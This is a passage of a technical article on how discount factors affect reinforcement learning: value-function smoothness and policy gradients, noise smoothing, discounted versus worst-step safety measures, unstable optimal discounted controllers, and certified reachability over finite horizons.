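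If $\lambda$ is below $\ln(1/\gamma)$, the geometric series converges and the value function is Lipschitz at the starting state, with a constant proportional to $1/(1-\gamma\mathrm{e}^\lambda)$. (The paper prints the denominator as $1-(\lambda+\ln\gamma)$, which is a slip. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\mathrm{e}^\lambda=1.05$, the correct fraction is 18.2 and the printed one is 0.95.)

The paper's example of a sharp exponent is a loop that multiplies the state by $\theta>1$ and clips the result to $[-1,1]$. The cost at each step is the state's distance from zero. A run that starts at zero has zero cost, but any other run ends up at $-1$ or $1$. For $\theta=1.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the exponent is 0.58. The total discounted cost is about 1.45 for a start at 0.01 and about 0.108 for a start at 0.0001, so moving the start a hundred times closer to zero reduces the cost only 13-fold.

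Maran and colleagues use almost the same system, with a multiplier of 1.15. At $\gamma=0.75$, the value function has a slope of 7.27 at zero, which is exactly the Lipschitz constant from the formula. At $\gamma=0.9$, the slope at zero is infinite.

The result matters for training because a policy gradient method repeatedly estimates the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters, then moves the parameters in the direction that improves the return. Wang and colleagues prove that the return, as a function of these parameters, has the same Hölder exponent as the value function. If the return is not differentiable, there is no gradient to estimate, and collecting more runs does not help.

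The theorem guarantees a minimum of smoothness, so it does not prove that every chaotic system has a rough return. With a constant reward, for example, the return would be flat whatever the dynamics. The paper therefore tests three simulated tasks with neural network policies. It varies the parameters slightly at random and measures how the spread of the returns depends on the size of the variation, to estimate the Hölder exponent.

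For an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the estimated exponent at $\gamma=0.9$ was 0.99, so the return was smooth. For the acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum, it was 0.43. If the theorem's formula describes the acrobot exactly, its exponent at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 0.04, so making a parameter change ten times smaller reduces the resulting change in return by only 9 percent. On the one-legged hopper, the return along the estimated gradient was almost a straight line at $\gamma=0.8$, uneven at 0.9 and extremely rough at 0.99.

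These experiments added up only the first 1,000 rewards. A finite sum of smooth functions is smooth, so the total has a true slope if the dynamics, policy and reward are smooth. But with $\gamma L=1.04$, the last step alone could contribute a slope of order $10^{17}$, which is too steep to guide a parameter update of any practical size.

### Noise restores the slope

Policy gradients nevertheless work on many difficult tasks, partly because of random noise. Harder and Peitz prove that adding Gaussian noise to the state at every step makes the value function differentiable, provided the reward is bounded and differentiable. The noise averages the return over nearby states, which removes its smallest-scale variations. The value function can still be steep, since for the chaotic map with $\gamma=0.8$ and noise of standard deviation 0.01, their gradient formula allows slopes of up to about 160.

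Maran and colleagues add noise to the actions of both the expert and the imitator. The bound on the difference between their returns is then proportional to the action error again, without any condition on $\gamma L$. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is at most $1/(\sigma(1-\gamma)^2)$. For $\sigma=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ it is 1,000, so an average action error of 0.001 could still reduce the return by a tenth of its largest possible value.

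That bound compares the imitator with a noisy expert, so it is of little use if the noise makes the expert perform badly. In tests with three learning algorithms on three simulated tasks, noise with a standard deviation close to half the action range caused no significant drop in the expert's return in at least seven of the nine cases.

In a follow-up paper, *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) explain how noise affects training. A policy gradient method usually draws each action from a Gaussian distribution around the policy's preferred action. It therefore optimises an average of the return over nearby actions, and this average has a slope even if the return itself does not. The mathematics is the same as for heat spreading through a metal bar, with the noise variance in place of time, so narrow peaks and dips in the return disappear first.

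Sometimes the best policy lies on a narrow peak in the return. This was true for a simulated quadrotor, where the noise needed to smooth the return also averaged away the optimum. When the hopper had to stand, training failed with too little noise because the return stayed rough, and with too much because the optimum disappeared.

### Inferring the state deviation from the return

A small discounted loss limits the state deviation only if the reward registers every deviation. Suppose the reward is exactly $-e_t$, so that the nominal run earns zero and each unit of deviation costs one. No term in the loss can then cancel another, and a total loss of $B$ implies

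$$e_t\le \frac{B}{\gamma^t}.$$

With $B=1.64$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the deviation is at most 4.7 at step 10 but could be as large as 62,000 at step 100. Even with this ideal reward, the return constrains the state only weakly after the first few dozen steps.

Most rewards provide less information. The constant $L_r$ limits how much a deviation can change the reward, but a deviation may not change it at all. If a walking robot earns reward only for forward speed, it can drift sideways without losing reward. A deviation may also increase the reward for a while and offset a later loss, so two runs can have equal returns and very different states.

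The large deviations in the running example can actually occur, since a system with one state variable and a steady push attains the bound. With the reward $-e_t$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this system loses a total of 1.64 in discounted reward, while its state at step 200 is 3,460 away from the nominal one. In any loop with $L$ between 1 and $1/\gamma$, the deviation can likewise grow exponentially while the discounted loss stays bounded. For $\gamma=0.9$, this range includes loops whose deviations double every seven steps.

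A rough value function doesn't reliably indicate danger either. For the map $4x(1-x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the value function is not differentiable at any point once $\gamma$ is at least one half, yet the state never leaves the interval. If the whole interval is safe, an error that moves the starting state within it cannot make the system unsafe.

Raising $\gamma$ gives later deviations more weight. At $\gamma=0.99$, the reward at step 200 has a weight of 13 percent instead of less than a billionth. But the threshold falls to $L=1.01$, so in the running example, a discount factor high enough for the drift to noticeably affect the return also makes the return far more sensitive to small errors. The return may then be too rough for a policy gradient method to improve.

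## What a finite horizon shows that a discounted return does not

A discounted return adds up the discounted rewards from every step of a run, so many good steps can make up for a bad one. But a robot that leaves its safe set even once has failed the safety requirement, however well it did at every other step.

### The worst step decides

Let the *safety margin* $m(x)$ be positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The run is safe up to step $H$ exactly when

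$$\min_{0\le t\le H} m(x_t)\ \ge\ 0,$$

or equivalently when the maximum of $-m(x_t)$ over these steps is not above zero. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason to limit the highest cost along a trajectory instead of the discounted sum. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) builds the horizon into the training goal, which is to make a run safe for at least $K$ steps with the highest possible probability.

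In the running example, with $L=1.05$ and $L_a\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound first permits a deviation of 1 at step 37. If the nominal run stays at distance 1 from the edge of the safe set, the robot may leave the set at that step. At $\gamma=0.9$, a one-off penalty of 1 at step 37 reduces the discounted return by only 0.02. An extra reward of 0.0021 at every step would more than offset that loss. If the robot stayed outside the set and incurred the penalty at every later step too, the total loss would be 0.2.

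A larger penalty does not really solve this, because it would have to be about 49 at step 37 and 38,000 at step 100 to count as much as a loss of 1 at the start.

Many methods for safe reinforcement learning assign a separate cost to unsafe states and limit its expected discounted sum. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that this limit applies to an average over starting states and trajectories, so a policy can satisfy it even when some trajectories are unsafe.

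With a suitable cost, such a limit can still bound the probability that a trajectory is ever unsafe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires the expected sum from step 0 to step $T$ to be at most zero. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe states is then at most $\delta$, and so is the probability that the trajectory is ever unsafe. With a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1, that probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$.

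For $\delta=0.05$ and $T=100$, the probability of an unsafe run can reach 8.6 percent at $\gamma=0.99$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the guarantee is empty, since even a policy that is certain to be unsafe at one step satisfies the constraint if that step comes after step 50. The paper's repair replaces $\delta/(T+1)$ by

$$\frac{\delta\,\gamma^T(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{T+1}},$$

which restores the guarantee but makes the constraint stricter. At $\gamma=0.9$ the allowance per step shrinks from 0.0005 to about 0.00000013. A failure at the very first step could then have a probability of only about one in a million.

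### How far ahead a discount factor looks

The discount weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the *effective horizon*. A constant reward has the same discounted total as it would have undiscounted over that many steps, which is 10 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

More than a third of the total weight lies beyond this point, so it is not a sharp cut-off. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore defines the effective horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction $\eta$ of the weight. For these weights it is $\log_\gamma\eta$, rounded up, which for $\eta=0.01$ gives 44 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma=0.99$.

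Published figures for the effective horizon differ for this reason. For $\gamma=0.99$, *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) gives 100 steps, and *Markov flow policy* (2024) gives 300, when a reward's weight has fallen to about 5 percent. Both are much shorter than the 1,000 steps over which researchers usually evaluate policies on MuJoCo tasks. *Markov flow policy* uses the term "train-test bias" for the mismatch between discounted training and undiscounted testing.

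Suppose one walking policy earns 1 per step but falls at step 60 and earns nothing afterwards, while a more careful one earns 0.95 per step and never falls. At $\gamma=0.9$ the first has a discounted return of 9.98 and the second 9.5, so maximizing this return selects the policy that falls. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps the returns are 60 and 950. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 is enough to favor the careful policy, since the discounted returns are then 45 and 95.

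The obvious remedy is to choose $\gamma$ of at least $1-1/T$ for an evaluation over $T$ steps. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* notes that even the last step then keeps a weight of about 37 percent. For 1,000 steps this means $\gamma=0.999$, which lowers the threshold $1/\gamma$ from the previous section to $L=1.001$. A higher $\gamma$ can also slow learning. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) found that lower discount factors significantly reduced the experience needed on two of its three tasks, although the tasks last up to 2,000 steps and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.00004 of its value at $\gamma=0.99$.

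Even an undiscounted score doesn't measure what happens after the last step of the run. Some cart-pole networks, for example, completed a perfect training run and then became unstable.

### When the best discounted controller is unstable

So far the instability has come from errors or a badly trained policy. Discounting can also make an unstable loop optimal, even with an exact model and perfect actions.

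Take the system $x'=1.05x+u$ and minimise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(0.0001\,x_t^2+u_t^2\right).$$

This is a *linear quadratic regulator* problem, which has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The best policy has the form $u=-kx$, and the lowest total cost from a start at $x$ is $px^2$, where

$$p=0.0001+\frac{1.05^2\,\gamma p}{1+\gamma p},\qquad k=\frac{1.05\,\gamma p}{1+\gamma p}.$$

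At $\gamma=0.9$ the solution is $p=0.0071$ and $k=0.0067$. The closed loop multiplies the state by 1.043 at every step, so a state that starts at 1 reaches 69 after 100 steps. If each action is also off by 0.01 in the same direction, the deviation at that step is about 16.

With $\gamma=1$ the optimal gain is 0.099 and the closed-loop factor is 0.951, so the same action errors never cause a deviation above 0.21. But at $\gamma=0.9$, starting from 1, this stabilising controller has a total discounted cost of 0.053, more than seven times that of the unstable controller.

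A change of variables explains the result. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, multiply the state and action at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t/2}$. This turns the discounted problem into an ordinary one for a system whose dynamics are multiplied by $\sqrt\gamma$. The optimal controller has to make only the rescaled state shrink, and for this a closed-loop factor below $1/\sqrt{0.9}\approx1.054$ is enough. The system in the example meets that condition without any control. (The square root appears because the cost grows with the square of the state.)

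*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) derives the continuous-time version. If the discount weight is $\mathrm{e}^{-t/\tau}$, the growth rates of the true closed loop are $1/(2\tau)$ higher than those of the loop in the equivalent undiscounted problem. A stable solution exists only if $\tau$ is large enough.

A finite discounted cost therefore doesn't imply that the cost of each step stays small. In *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees*, Granzotto (2019) notes that only the weighted cost has to approach zero. In the example, the cost of a step grows by 8.9 percent per step while its weight falls by 10 percent. Granzotto also recalls that Rudolf Kalman, who solved the undiscounted problem, complained that engineers often wrongly assumed that an optimal system is stable.

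The controller can even destabilise a system that is stable on its own. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give an example with two state variables. At a discount factor of $\gamma=0$, the optimal controller does nothing, so the system remains stable. The optimal closed loop is unstable for $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.12, and stable again above 0.12.

### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

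Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, proved that if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the optimal controller for a nonlinear system brings the state from any chosen bounded region of starts into any chosen neighbourhood of the target. The result requires that some sequence of actions can keep the total cost bounded, and that every lasting departure from the target adds to the cost.

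Gaitsgory and colleagues give a test for how close is enough. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest discounted cost from $x$, and suppose it is at most $C$ times the smallest cost that any action could incur at the current step. The optimal loop is stable if

$$C<\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

so $C$ has to be smaller than the effective horizon. To see why, let $g$ be the cost of the current step and $x'$ the next state. Since $V(x)=g+\gamma V(x')$,

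$$V(x')-V(x)=\frac{(1-\gamma)V(x)-g}{\gamma}.$$

The condition makes the right side negative everywhere except at the target. $V$ is then a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the target that decreases at every step.

The test can be much too strict. In the example above, $C=p/0.0001$ is about 71 at $\gamma=0.9$, where the limit is 10. The test succeeds only for $\gamma$ above 0.9990, but the optimal loop is stable for $\gamma$ above 0.951. Gaitsgory and colleagues also compare $V$ with the cost of the action the controller actually takes. That cost is larger, so the condition is easier to satisfy. de Brusse and colleagues prove another condition for linear systems that still works in some cases where $V$ is not a Lyapunov function.

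The table gives the discount factor above which each condition guarantees stability. The middle column is for a system with two state variables. Without control, the first variable doubles at every step, and the second becomes twice its old value plus the old value of the first.

| Condition | $x'=1.05x+u$ | Example of Gaitsgory and colleagues | Example of de Brusse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
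| $V$ compared with the smallest possible cost | 0.9990 | 0.846 | – |
| $V$ compared with the actual cost | 0.951 | 0.334 | 0.97 |
| New condition for linear systems | 0.951 | – | 0.30 |
| True threshold | 0.951 | 0.311 | 0.12 |

For a known linear system, an engineer can compute the closed-loop eigenvalues. The conditions are more useful when a program has learned an estimate of $V$ but nobody has an exact model. Postoyan, Granzotto and colleagues (2019) allow for errors in that estimate in *Stability guarantees for nonlinear discrete-time systems controlled by approximate value iteration*. They prove stability if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and the errors are small enough, and give an explicit bound for one class of systems. They warn that such bounds are likely to be conservative and suggest using them mainly for qualitative guidance. In the example, their bound also requires $\gamma$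 above 0.9990, even without approximation errors.

One can increase the cost of being away from the target instead of raising $\gamma$. Raising the state cost from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers the true threshold on $\gamma$ for $x'=1.05x+u$ from 0.951 to 0.80, so the optimal controller at $\gamma=0.9$ is stable. De Brusse and colleagues keep both $\gamma$ and the cost fixed and search for a stabilising controller that is nearly optimal. In their examples this did not reduce performance significantly, but in the scalar example, just stopping the growth requires $k=0.05$, which raises the total cost from 0.0071 to 0.026.

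### A discounted measure that keeps its sign

Discounting does not have to hide failures if the measure takes the worst step instead of a sum. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, use such a measure for *reach-avoid* problems, in which the system must reach a target without violating a constraint on the way. Let $r(x)$ be positive exactly when the state is in the target, and $c(x)$ positive exactly when the constraints hold. For a trajectory that tries to finish at step $t$, the discounted measure is

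$$\min\left\{\gamma^t r(x_t),\ \min_{0\le\tau\le t}\gamma^\tau c(x_\tau)\right\}.$$

Multiplying a margin by a positive weight below one shrinks it but does not change its sign. A single negative term therefore makes the minimum negative, however many good steps there are.

In the running example under a steady push, the margin is $1-e_t$. Its discounted sum over steps 0 to 40 is 8.6 at $\gamma=0.9$, although the robot leaves the safe set at step 37. The minimum of the discounted margins is small, about $-0.003$, but its sign correctly indicates a failure.

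The value function gives the best result that a policy can guarantee against the worst disturbances, with the finishing time chosen freely. For every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, it is positive exactly at the states from which the system can reach the target safely.

If $L_f$, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the state, satisfies $\gamma L_f<1$, this value function is also Lipschitz, with a constant at most the larger of the constants of $r$ and $c$. If the initial state moves by a small distance $\delta$, the discounted margin at step $t$ changes by at most $(\gamma L_f)^t\,\delta$ times that larger constant. The factor $(\gamma L_f)^t$ is largest at step 0, where it equals 1. A discounted sum adds these factors instead, which gave a constant of 18.2 in the running example at $\gamma=0.9$.

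Without discounting, the value function can jump. Li and colleagues illustrate this with $x'=1.01x+0.01(u+d)$, where the action $u$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and the disturbance $d$ between $-0.5$ and 0.5. The target is $x<-1$, and the state must stay above $-2$. At $x=0.5$, the drift and the worst disturbance cancel the strongest possible action, so the system cannot get closer to the target. From slightly below 0.5, it can reach the target, but only after a long time. The undiscounted value therefore jumps at 0.5, while the discounted value falls smoothly towards zero because a late arrival has little weight.

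### The powers return in the certificate

Li and colleagues learn the value function with neural networks. One network controls the system and another chooses the disturbances. The learned values are approximate, so a positive value does not prove that a starting state is safe. Li and colleagues therefore certify small balls of starting states separately.

For each ball, the method simulates $T$ steps from its centre without disturbances and records the actions. It then bounds how far the state could be from this simulation if the system executes the same actions from another start in the ball, with disturbances. If the start is off by at most $\rho$ and each disturbance has size at most $d$, the distance at step $t$ is at most

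$$\Delta_t=L_f^t\,\rho+L_d\,d\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}L_f^\tau,$$

where $L_d$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the disturbance. This is the Grönwall bound again, without any discount. Since the actions are fixed in advance, $L_f$ describes the dynamics alone, and the bound gives no credit for feedback.

To account for this distance, the method subtracts $L_r\Delta_t$ from the simulated value of $r$ and $L_c\Delta_t$ from that of $c$, where $L_r$ and $L_c$ are their Lipschitz constants. If, after this subtraction, $r$ is positive at some step up to $T$ and $c$ stays positive until then, every start in the ball is safe. Li and colleagues also multiply these margins by powers of $\gamma$, but only the signs of the margins matter, so for a given policy $\gamma$ does not affect which balls pass.

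They used $T=15$ for drone racing and $T=30$ for highway driving, and report that $\gamma=0.95$ met the Lipschitz condition in both. This implies that $L_f$ is below 1.053, so the sum of its powers is at most 22 over 15 steps and 70 over 30. A ball that passes still passes when $T$ increases, because a larger $T$ only adds later chances to reach the target. These later chances are harder to certify when $L_f$ is above 1, because $\Delta_t$ keeps growing.

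The tighter method uses *second-order cone programming*, a type of convex optimisation that can include limits on a vector's length. It searches for the disturbances and starting state that come closest to violating each condition. It therefore accounts for the direction of a deviation, whereas the Lipschitz method assumes that every deviation reduces the margin as quickly as possible. The Lipschitz check is faster, but both ran at 10 checks per second in the experiments.

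In the drone task, one small drone had to overtake another on the way through a gate of radius 0.3 metres while avoiding the air pushed down by the other's propellers. The other drone's acceleration was uncertain by up to 0.1 metres per second squared. In the highway simulation, a car had to overtake another while avoiding oncoming traffic. The table gives the share of sampled starts from which each policy succeeded under random disturbances.

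| Policy | Drone, learned safe set | Drone, certified set | Highway, learned safe set | Highway, certified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 62.8% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 80.1% | 99.5% | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | did not converge | did not converge | 95.7% | 94.5% |
| Li and colleagues | 88.9% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |

The other three are standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning. The comparison somewhat favors Li and colleagues, because their method selected the sets that the starts come from. The difference between their two drone results is more informative. About one in nine starts that the learned value function classified as safe led to a failure, but none of the sampled starts in the certified set did.

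They also flew real drones from 50 certified starts and succeeded from all of them, not counting a few crashes they attributed to low batteries or motion-tracking failures. The certificate covers only disturbances up to the assumed size, so it does not cover such faults.

The choice of $\gamma$ still matters for training. A small $\gamma$ makes the policy reach the target sooner, but it also gives a safe trajectory that arrives late a value close to zero. A margin at step 30 keeps 21 percent of its weight at $\gamma=0.95$ but less than a billionth at $\gamma=0.5$. A small numerical error can make such a value negative, so the learned set becomes too small. A large $\gamma$ can make the value function discontinuous, which destabilises learning.

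### How much remains certified as the horizon grows

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) measures the loss directly. It studies a sequence model instead of a controller, but an input error passes through the model's state from step to step in the same way. The state matrix has a max norm of 0.999 in one version of the model and 1.091 in the other. The table gives the share of test cases that remain certified for input errors of up to 0.0001.

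| Horizon | Norm 0.999 | Norm 1.091 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 64 steps | 62.9% | 42.1% |

Beyond 64 steps both curves level off. For the contracting model, the paper attributes this to the reachable set having reached its final size. A norm of 0.999 is not enough to establish that, because after 64 steps the sum of its powers is 62, only 6 percent of its limit of 1,000. For the other model, the paper attributes the levelling off to the safety margins of the test cases. If many cases have large margins, that could also explain much of the contracting model's curve.

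*Certified World Models* (2026) finds that the certified horizon of a learned model grows only like $\log(1/\epsilon)/\lambda$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the error and $\lambda$ is a Lyapunov exponent. The Grönwall bound gives the same slow gain from better accuracy. The paper also tested whether observing the system again within that horizon keeps it from drifting into an unsafe region. The result was inconclusive because the failure rate did not depend on how often the system was observed. The failures came from a weak planner, so a longer certified horizon would not have prevented them.

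Frequent observation can still keep the reachable sets small. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes a new certified reachable set each time the robot replans, starting from the current state and its uncertainty. Training penalises large reachable sets and gradually lengthens the horizon. Each set covers only the next plan, so guaranteeing the whole run would also require proving that a safe plan always exists at the next replanning step.

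For a stable loop, checking a finite number of steps can be enough to show safety for all time. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) calculates a time by which the trajectory must have entered a small safe ball around its target. The trajectory then stays in that ball, so only the steps before that time need checking.

The argument also works with persistent action errors if the ball is large enough. In the running example with $L=0.95$, a run that starts at distance 1 from the target is within 0.3 after 41 steps, even if every action error pushes it away. It then stays within 0.3, because at that distance the loop removes at least 0.015 per step and an action error adds at most 0.01. If the ball of radius 0.3 lies in the safe set, checking the first 41 steps certifies the entire run. With $L=1.05$ the bound grows without limit, so no finite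 check based on it can certify the entire run.
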